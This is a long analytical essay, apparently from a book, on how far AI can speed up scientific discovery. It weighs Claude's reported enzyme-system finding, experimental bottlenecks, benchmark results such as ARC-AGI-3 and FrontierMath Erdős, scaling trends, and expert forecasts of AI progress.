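On 23 September Anthropic announced a discovery in biology. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. They first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeated DNA, and Anthropic wanted to know whether AI could find other oddities like it.

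Anthropic asked Claude to search for new *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, nearly 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a database of 1.94 billion groups of similar proteins and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent read a stretch of viral DNA directly as a string of letters and found a short sequence that repeated at regular intervals, although the instructions hadn't mentioned repeats. The repeats were next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase and a gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART.

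Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's biologists then tested part of the idea by putting the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria, which produced small RNA molecules from them. But they haven't shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does. ART resembles CRISPR only in part. According to SMARTmania, it lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR.

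Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery wasn't new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had studied these enzymes since 2022, calling them "jumbotrons". He is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group says it had also found the repeats more than a year before Anthropic did, partly by analysing the same 2022 experiment on infected bacteria that Claude later used. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that many people in the field knew of the work, but Mestre's group hadn't published it.

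But they had shared it with Claude. Mestre used the model to help with his dissertation and a draft paper on jumbotrons, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists can't see them. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says he has no proof. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists gave the search more direction than the announcement suggests. The scientists supplied five example enzymes, but the company hasn't published its exact prompts.

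Outsiders can't tell how independent Claude was unless Anthropic releases the prompts and a record of the search. Two groups can easily find the same thing without copying, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* mentions a Stanford team that had independently described a comparable system. In any case, Mestre's work shows that people were able to find ART, so Claude's achievement, if it found the system unaided, was speed.

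Even that speed applies only to the search. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told Scripps News that most of the work is in turning an "interesting pattern" into "useful knowledge". Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and only turned the system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA in 2012.

### Why thinking alone isn't enough

Kelly, who doubts that intelligence can be ranked on one scale, uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough information. Someone has to do more experiments, and a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. He says physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

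Kelly argues that simulations don't remove this limit, because a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers must then check, at nature's speed, whether the missing part mattered. What is left out often doesn't matter. Astronomers can predict a planet's position centuries ahead while ignoring nearly everything about the planet except its mass. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's final shape correctly without following its atoms as it folds. But people could rely on AlphaFold only after comparing its predictions with real structures, as Kelly's argument implies.

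Kelly's remark about the collider goes too far. Einstein explained Mercury's odd orbit without any new measurement of the planet, and more intelligent physicists might find similar clues in existing data. He is right that they would eventually run out of such clues, but nobody knows how many there are.

### The arithmetic of a faster project

Suppose researchers spend 60 weeks of a 100-week project thinking (reading, planning, analysing and writing) and the other 40 running experiments. If AI makes the thinking 1,000 times faster, the 60 weeks shrink to about ten hours. The experiments still take 40 weeks, so the project goes only 2.5 times faster.

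Computer engineers know this calculation as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. The table gives the result for different shares.

| Share of time spent thinking | Project speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Project speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
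| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.98 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.91 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 91.0 |

When thinking takes 60 per cent of research time, making it 1,000 times faster is hardly better than making it 10 times faster. The difference becomes large only when thinking takes almost all of the time, as in pure mathematics.

One small, real example is the chemistry test in Anthropic's August report, in which Claude took 23 minutes to turn the raw signal from a laboratory instrument into a finished analysis of a compound. Its result matched the laboratory's own. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, more than 200 times as long as Claude took, but most of that time was waiting. The staff analyse one molecule at a time, with other jobs in between, and typically spent only about two minutes of hands-on work on each spectrum. Claude saved time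 by removing the wait, which a second technician might also have done.

Medicine has far longer waits. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a drug target for a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design a drug called rentosertib. It says this took about 18 months, including laboratory work. The drug was then tested in a trial with 71 patients, and promising results were published in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air than before, and those on a placebo slightly less. By the time the results were published, more than four years had passed since the design stage, and the drug still needed larger trials. If AI had done the first 18 months' work instantly, it would have saved only about a quarter of the time up to that point.

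### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of this. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", just as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or field. An extra worker adds little if there is no land left to farm. Likewise, extra intelligence adds little where progress is limited by the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of the problem, the laws of physics or the rules people make.

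Amodei argues that intelligence can find ways around many of these limits over time. He predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. His main evidence is that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of tools and techniques, such as CRISPR, and that the same few researchers often invent several of them. If these advances depend on rare talent, more talent should produce more of them. But successful researchers also attract money, staff and good laboratories, so their record doesn't show how much of their success came from intelligence. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the prediction, because he runs a company that sells AI.

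Amodei's tenfold figure cannot hold for the 100-week project if the experiments still take 40 weeks. For the project to take 10 weeks, AI would have to make the thinking almost instant and also cut the experiments to about a quarter of their length, or to an eighth if they originally took 80 weeks. Whether he is right therefore depends on how much AI's better reasoning can shorten experiments.

AI can reduce the number of experiments needed. With a success rate of 12 per cent, a protein designer needs to test about eight designs for each one that works. At Claude's best rate of 35 per cent, the number falls to about three. But laboratories test many designs side by side, and testing three takes about as long as testing eight, so the higher success rate makes the project cheaper without necessarily making it faster. It saves time when each experiment can't start until the previous one has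 finished.

More effective drugs would also need smaller trials, which researchers could fill sooner. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. Researchers need about 400 people in each group to detect an effect a fifth as large as the normal variation between patients, but only about 100 if the effect is twice that size. Even so, if a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks over five years, its first patients have to take it for five years, unless researchers can find an earlier sign that it works.

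Old data can sometimes replace new experiments, as when Claude used the 2022 measurements to check that infected bacteria produce RNA from ART's repeats. Published papers can be just as useful. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade reaching the same idea and hadn't yet published it. Penadés later said that everything the system needed was already in print, but scattered among different papers. Nobody had combined that information, so progress on this question was limited by thinking rather than by a lack of new experiments.

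Parallel work helps most when experiments don't depend on each other. Claude designed binders for all 15 targets at once, and a hundred laboratories could test a hundred drugs. Working in parallel produces more discoveries per year, but it doesn't shorten any single project, and it requires more laboratories. Robots could staff some of them, but Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told Scripps News that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

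An earlier robotic laboratory, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. AI planned the recipes and interpreted the X-ray measurements. A group including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. Many of the products were probably known compounds that the software had misidentified. The robots had sped up the mixing and heating, but people still had to check what they had made.

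### Whether AI could slow science down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further than Kelly. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025) they point out that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously over the past century, while most attempts to measure progress find that it has stayed level or slowed. Researchers may therefore lack something other than papers, such as the time to understand each other's results and take new ideas seriously. If so, using AI to write more papers is like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth, which makes the queue longer.

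They also worry that AI lets scientists make good predictions from a bad theory. Medieval astronomers put the Earth at the centre and still predicted the planets' positions fairly well, by adding small circles to the planets' paths. With a neural network they could have made even better predictions and had less reason to look for a new theory. Research that uses AI can also simply be wrong. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers, in 17 fields, affected by *leakage*, where information from the test data gets into a model's training and makes its results look better than they are.

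Evidence that progress is getting harder predates today's AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) found that the growth research produces, divided by the number of researchers, halved about every 13 years in the United States economy as a whole. The semiconductor industry, for example, needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

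At that rate, a one-off 2.5-fold increase in what each researcher achieves would make up for about 17 years of decline, and a tenfold increase for about 43. If the decline continued afterwards, the machines would have to keep improving to stay ahead of it. The measure is open to question because it counts every doubling as equal progress, although the latest doubling added billions of transistors to a chip and the early ones only thousands. It also covers economic growth and technology rather than how well people understand nature.

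Early studies of AI's effect on science show mixed results. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a range of topics almost 5 per cent narrower, measured on a map that placed similar papers close together. This is probably because AI works best where there are plenty of data, which draws scientists towards well-studied questions.

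Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found signs of the opposite. They used software to detect preprints written with a chatbot's help. After researchers started using chatbots, their output rose by a third or more, and they cited a wider variety of earlier work. Both findings can be true, since someone can read more widely and still choose a popular topic. Hao and colleagues also covered decades of machine learning, most of it before chatbots existed.

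Neither study was an experiment, so we can't tell how much of the extra output AI caused. Ambitious scientists probably take up new tools sooner and would publish more anyway. Both studies support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because they find many more papers without showing a matching increase in knowledge. Kusumegi and colleagues add that polished writing is no longer a rough sign of a good paper, which makes the reviewers' job harder.

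The one study that seemed to measure AI's effect on discovery more directly turned out to be unusable. The 2024 preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials when they had an AI tool. In 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data or the research.

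### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

Anthropic says that most recent discoveries with AI have been in areas where people can check the results fairly quickly. Similarly, the University of British Columbia's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) reports that a system called the AI Scientist can carry out every step of a research project, but so far only in computer science, where the experiments are themselves programs.

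Wrong ideas cost less when they can be checked quickly. Suppose one in a hundred of a machine's ideas is right. In mathematics, the machine can write all hundred as Lean proofs, and Lean's proof checker will reject the 99 bad ones for very little money. But if each idea requires a three-month experiment on mice that costs £10,000, finding the good one will cost about a million pounds.

Experiments also give wrong answers fairly often, unlike Lean's kernel when it checks a proof. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 treatments, of which 10 work. Researchers test each one using the usual statistical standard, which passes 5 per cent of useless treatments, in trials large enough to detect 80 per cent of the good ones. They will find about 8 treatments that work and about 50 that only seem to, so roughly six out of every seven apparent successes will be false. Repeating the trials can weed these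 out, but it takes more time. If the system proposes more treatments of the same quality, the proportion of false successes stays the same and researchers have more trials to repeat.

Training makes the difference larger. A model learning to prove theorems can make millions of attempts and find out at once which worked. Testing Claude's protein designs took weeks of laboratory work and produced 1,320 such results. A mathematical problem also usually comes with everything needed, in principle, to solve it, whereas the cause of a disease may involve a molecule that nobody has measured.

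Some parts of experimental science are closer to mathematics than others. Predicting protein structures suited AI because the Protein Data Bank held 170,000 solved examples and CASP scored new predictions reliably. Researchers could build similar archives for other problems, such as how cells respond to different drugs, and machines might then make progress there as quickly as AlphaFold did. For Alzheimer's disease, machines would have only a few hundred past drug trials to learn from, most of them failures, and each new trial takes years.

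## Whether today's systems are an early stage: tests, trends and forecasts

AI's progress on slow work such as drug trials depends partly on how much it improves. Step 6 of the argument is that today's AI is an early stage on the way to machines far more intelligent than people. We can't settle this with physics, so the evidence has to come from controlled tests, the trend in their results, and forecasts. Most of the forecasts failed to predict the biggest event of 2026.

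### How to recognise an early stage

Silicon solar cells are a clear case of a technology that has moved from an early stage to a late one. In 1954 Bell Labs demonstrated a cell that turned about 6 per cent of the energy in sunlight into electricity. Physicists have since calculated that an ordinary silicon cell can never convert more than about 29 per cent. The best laboratory cells now convert over 27 per cent, and each further gain is tiny.

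A technology is probably at an early stage if it keeps improving steadily, the inputs behind the improvement haven't run out, and it is still far from a known limit. In AI, people can measure the improvement and estimate the inputs, but they know of no limit equivalent to the 29 per cent. Physics allows vastly more computation than anyone now uses, but no one has a theory that predicts how much scientific skill that computation would produce.

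### A test that lasted six months

The computer scientist François Chollet began the ARC-AGI tests in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20 per cent for five years. In 2024, more than 1,430 teams entered a competition with a $600,000 prize for passing 85 per cent, and the winner reached 55.5 per cent. The best systems now score about 98 per cent.

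The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of simple video games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline, so finishing a game by trying everything earns little. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

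In March the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent in September. In a second set-up, Astra scored 99.9 per cent at a lower cost.

The two set-ups use different *harnesses*, the software that passes the game to the model and sends its moves back. In the standard harness, the model remembers only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness affected the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness with reasoning effort set to none. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came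 from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than Astra's score in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

The second harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with humans, since people remember their last move without having to write it down, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies. The widely repeated jump from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent is misleading because it mixes the two, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 coming from the standard harness. On the standard harness alone, the jump was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large.

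With the second harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it won. In its notes, Astra invented a compact algebraic shorthand for each game's objects and rules.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, described it as the only unsaturated benchmark of general agentic intelligence. Six months later the test was saturated, at least with one harness, at a score of 99.9 per cent. The score can barely rise from there, however much better the systems become, so AI progress would appear to stop to anyone watching only this test.

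A saturated benchmark therefore shows a system's minimum ability on that kind of task, but not its maximum. It may not measure the ability it was meant to measure. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that companies' training data can come to target a test, so that a high score is partly a result of practice. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most research. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and doesn't claim that Astra has it.

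### Sixty-eight problems nobody had solved

A test made of unsolved problems is harder to saturate, and a model can't have memorised the answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) created such a test because companies announce their successes but not their failures, which gives "a numerator without a denominator". Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose the 68 problems that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

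A model could try each problem only once, and had to stop when it had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. It had no internet connection, only a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean.

GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five. Together, these attempts cost over $220,000. Most of the other problems got two to five attempts each, without success.

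One of the three extra solutions is a disproof of the first problem on Bloom's website. The problem concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and he offered $500 for an answer. Astra found a disproof in two of its four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384. Both costs exceed the benchmark's $300 limit, so the problem counts as a failure in the official score of 3 per cent.

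That score quickly went out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. So a quarter of the problems, which were selected for their difficulty, were solved in about three months. The other 51 remained unsolved, but OpenAI hasn't said how many of them its model tried.

The official score may also understate what Astra can do in mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean is a separate task from finding it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages in ordinary prose, but people needed 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise it, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that they could cite in the prose version.

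Other tests show how strongly the success rate depends on the choice of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a run by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose agent attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in Lean and resolved nine. They also describe the second round of First Proof, in which mathematicians set ten questions that they had recently answered but not published. Four AI systems tried them, and expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten. The First Proof questions were known to have short proofs, while nobody knew whether the problems on Bloom's list had proofs of manageable length.

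### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing discovery more directly by training a model only on texts written up to 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The model couldn't have read the answer, and few would dispute that the discovery required a new idea.

Vahe Tshitoyan, Anubhav Jain and colleagues ran a small version of this test in 2019 with a much simpler program. It processed the abstracts of materials science papers and placed words that appear in similar contexts close together. Some materials ended up near the word "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity) although no one had published work on them for that purpose. The researchers then repeated the exercise using only abstracts published before various past dates. On average, the program's top 50 suggestions were about eight times as likely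 as a randomly chosen material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years.

This is good evidence that old papers contain clues to later discoveries. However, it measures what scientists went on to study, not what turned out to work. And the program only suggested new examples of a property that people already understood, whereas general relativity needed a new concept of gravity.

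Hassabis's test would be hard to run well. In 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich trained a language model on texts from before 1913, so that historians could explore how people thought at the time. They used 80 billion tokens, while large modern models train on more than 10 trillion. If such a model failed to find general relativity, it might be because it had too little text to learn from. A success could also be misleading. Old books often survive in later editions, whose modern introductions could reveal later discoveries, and a question that mentions gravity and acceleration together reveals part of Einstein's idea.

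### The trend and what drives it

Epoch combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that harder tests can measure progress after easier ones saturate. The method assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, then adjusts these values until the gap between them predicts the model's score on the benchmark. GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

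The single number doesn't show how scores vary by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The gains continued in November, though most of the figures come from the companies. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's measurements, it beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on an independent index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 74.2 per cent for the same model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.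 No model reached 10 per cent on the exam when it appeared in January 2025.

Not every ability is improving. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the new Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to identify what its user wants, a weakness he thought AI models no longer had.

So AI shows the first sign of an early stage. But a steep curve doesn't reveal how much lies ahead. Suppose some ability starts at 1, roughly doubles every year at first, and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling L. The usual S-shaped curve for this is

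L / (1 + (L − 1)/2^t),

where t is the time in years. With a ceiling of 100, the ability reaches 7.5 after three years. With a ceiling of 1,000, it reaches 7.9, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. After ten years the two values are 91 and 506. The early data show how fast the curve is rising but say almost nothing about L.

The Epoch index is even harder to extrapolate because its scale is arbitrary. A rise from 150 to 166 doesn't mean that capability grew by 11 per cent, and an equally valid scale could make the same results look like accelerating or slowing progress.

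The inputs are a better guide to how long the rise can last. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Better algorithms were also halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch, concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, with electricity as the tightest constraint.

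They can't grow this fast for long, though, because much of the growth comes from spending more money. Ben Cottier and colleagues, also in 2024, found that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If a training run costs a billion dollars in 2027, at that rate one would cost about a trillion in 2035 and 88 trillion in 2040. The first figure is close to 1 per cent of what the world now produces in a year, and the second is most of it. Spending will have to grow more slowly well before then, and progress will probably slow too unless better chips and algorithms compensate.

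The supply of human writing is also limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that companies would use up the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. Mathematics is less exposed to this shortage than most fields, because a model can train on its own attempted proofs once Lean has checked them.

One measure of language models does have a known lower limit. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the *perplexity* of its base models over time and proposed using it to track progress. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. It can't fall to 1, because nobody can predict every word a writer will choose.

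Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the floor in 2022. They trained more than 400 models and found that the prediction error, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, was close to

1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The last two terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow, but the 1.69 stays. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4, though a later reanalysis of the same results put the floor nearer 6. For the team's own largest model, the formula gives a perplexity of 6.9.

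By this measure, language models were already close to their limit in 2022, when they still made mistakes in long multiplication. Their abilities then improved greatly, even though perplexity could fall only a little further. Some of those gains came from other kinds of training, which the formula doesn't cover. So being near a measure's known limit may not mean that the technology is at a late stage.

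### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Spending could grow more slowly without slowing progress if AI did more of the research. AI has sped up its own development slightly in one measured case. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found a way to make an operation used in training the company's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

People's impressions of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI they took 19 per cent longer, though they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026, with newer tools, suggested a speed-up. But many programmers didn't submit tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, so METR couldn't measure the effect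 reliably.

Writing code is only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested more of the process by giving AI agents two research questions from unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and companies have released stronger models since July. Still, Chan and colleagues' estimates of accelerating progress apply once AI does all the work of AI research, which these agents couldn't do.

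Eliezer Yudkowsky expects this to change soon. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that mathematical ability has much in common with skill in AI research, and thinks AI may be good enough to start improving itself within months.

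The strength of this argument depends on how much of AI research can be tested. It is easy to measure whether a program trains a model faster, and AlphaEvolve succeeded at a task of that kind. It is harder to test whether a question is worth asking or a result means what it seems to mean, and in Kirgis's study the human authors made those judgements. Yudkowsky is probably right if most progress comes from many small, measurable improvements, but success in mathematics is weaker evidence if progress depends mainly on choosing the right direction.

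### The forecasts that missed the Riemann proof

A few days before Alpöge's announcement, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools users' predictions, was that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled in 2035. In July the median had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

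Experts did no better. In October Terence Tao suggested 2050. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted, Claude put the chance of a proof within about 40 days at 0.05 per cent and called any figure above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that he never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime, and that the full proof is "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

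Some forecasts look worse than they were because people quote only the median. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to solve one independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 the median was December 2035, but the 17 forecasters gave a 26.5 per cent chance of a date before 2030. Alpöge's proof doesn't count because he guided Claude and no journal has published it.

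It would easily count under a question about AI solving such a problem or substantially assisting in solving it, quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Metaculus user isinlor (2020) posted another question, *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*, with almost no deadline. In November 2025 forecasters gave it a 38 per cent chance. They had taken seriously the idea that a machine would solve the next problem before humans did, but expected it to take much longer.

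### Human-level AI: surveys, LeCun and Wilczek

Forecasts of human-level AI depend even more on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents had no settled view. The first date had also changed, from 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

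In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, defined as AI that beats 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. On Metaculus, which defines AGI differently, the median in July was 2032. All these forecasts came before the autumn's mathematical results.

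Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects machines to surpass people eventually, but in September 2026 he was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. In his view, today's systems are like the airship in Chalmers's example, successful but not an early version of what comes next.

LeCun has long argued that a language model's errors build up, but later evidence has weakened this argument. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, a 1,000-token answer avoids such errors only 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never does. Yet Claude helped to produce 17 million lines of valid Lean code, which is possible because a system can check its work and correct its mistakes.

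LeCun's other argument compares the data that children and language models learn from. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, as much as all the text that a large language model trains on. The child learns from this how objects move and fall, which LeCun thinks no amount of text can teach. He wants systems that learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data and use it to plan. He left Meta to start a company that builds them, so he has a commercial interest in being right.

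Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against LeCun's argument, because Astra worked out how unfamiliar game worlds behave. But those worlds are small, exact and free of accidents, unlike a kitchen. The mathematical proofs don't bear on his argument. If LeCun is right, today's methods could keep producing theorems for years without leading to a machine more intelligent than people in all ways.

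Frank Wilczek accepts the argument from physics but expects a long wait. In 2014 he signed the article with Hawking, Russell and Tegmark that called superhuman arrangements of matter physically possible. In *Ecology of Intelligence*, Wilczek (2019) wrote that AI would surpass human intelligence in "decades, if not centuries". In the same discussion he still said that the mind is based in matter, so an engineered entity could do anything a human can. When Seth Lloyd asked whether his main point was that this would happen, but slowly, he said yes.

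Wilczek's reasons were about engineering. Transistors are far faster than neurons, but he said each has perhaps a hundred connections while a neuron has thousands. Brains also grow from cells that copy themselves, and they learn by acting in the world, which he considered the most important advantage AI lacked. AI systems have since learned to prove famous theorems on ordinary chips without any of these advantages, so the hardware held them back less than he expected, at least in mathematics. Learning by acting in the world is still a weak point, as LeCun also says. Only seven years have passed, and no machine outperforms people in every way, so his forecast of "decades" could still be right.

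### What a failed forecast licenses

The superforecasters' miss is a reason to trust them less than someone who gave the event a higher probability. It doesn't show that they reason badly, because events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. If you had equal confidence in a forecaster who said 10 per cent and one who said 50, you should have five times as much confidence in the second after the proof.

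Metaculus users, superforecasters and mathematicians all erred in the same direction, but this is not much stronger evidence than a single miss would be. The three groups read the same news and each other's opinions, and the same event surprised them all, so they shared one mistake.

Forecasters have also expected progress too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ them. A list of surprises like the Riemann proof leaves out predicted advances that came late or not at all, so it can't show that forecasts of AI are generally too slow.

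The miss may also have happened because the Riemann hypothesis was easier than everyone thought. Häggström considers this explanation wishful thinking and quotes a reply by Nate Soares, who grants the point but says that much more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than expected. Soares is right that the explanation isn't reassuring. It is also less plausible because 17 of Bloom's 68 problems and hundreds of others were also solved in the same few months. The simpler explanation is that AI had become better at mathematics than forecasters realised.

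Anyone who forecast that AI would struggle with long-standing mathematical problems should now expect it to sooner solve other problems whose solutions a computer can check. This doesn't apply to forecasts about clinical trials or household robots, where the delays have other causes.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In the week after the Riemann proof, a prediction market's implied chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. Mowshowitz thinks 5 per cent was too low but calls the jump an overreaction. The Riemann proof showed that a machine could find a long argument for a statement that nearly everyone believed, but it didn't show whether a proof that P and NP differ is nearly as close.

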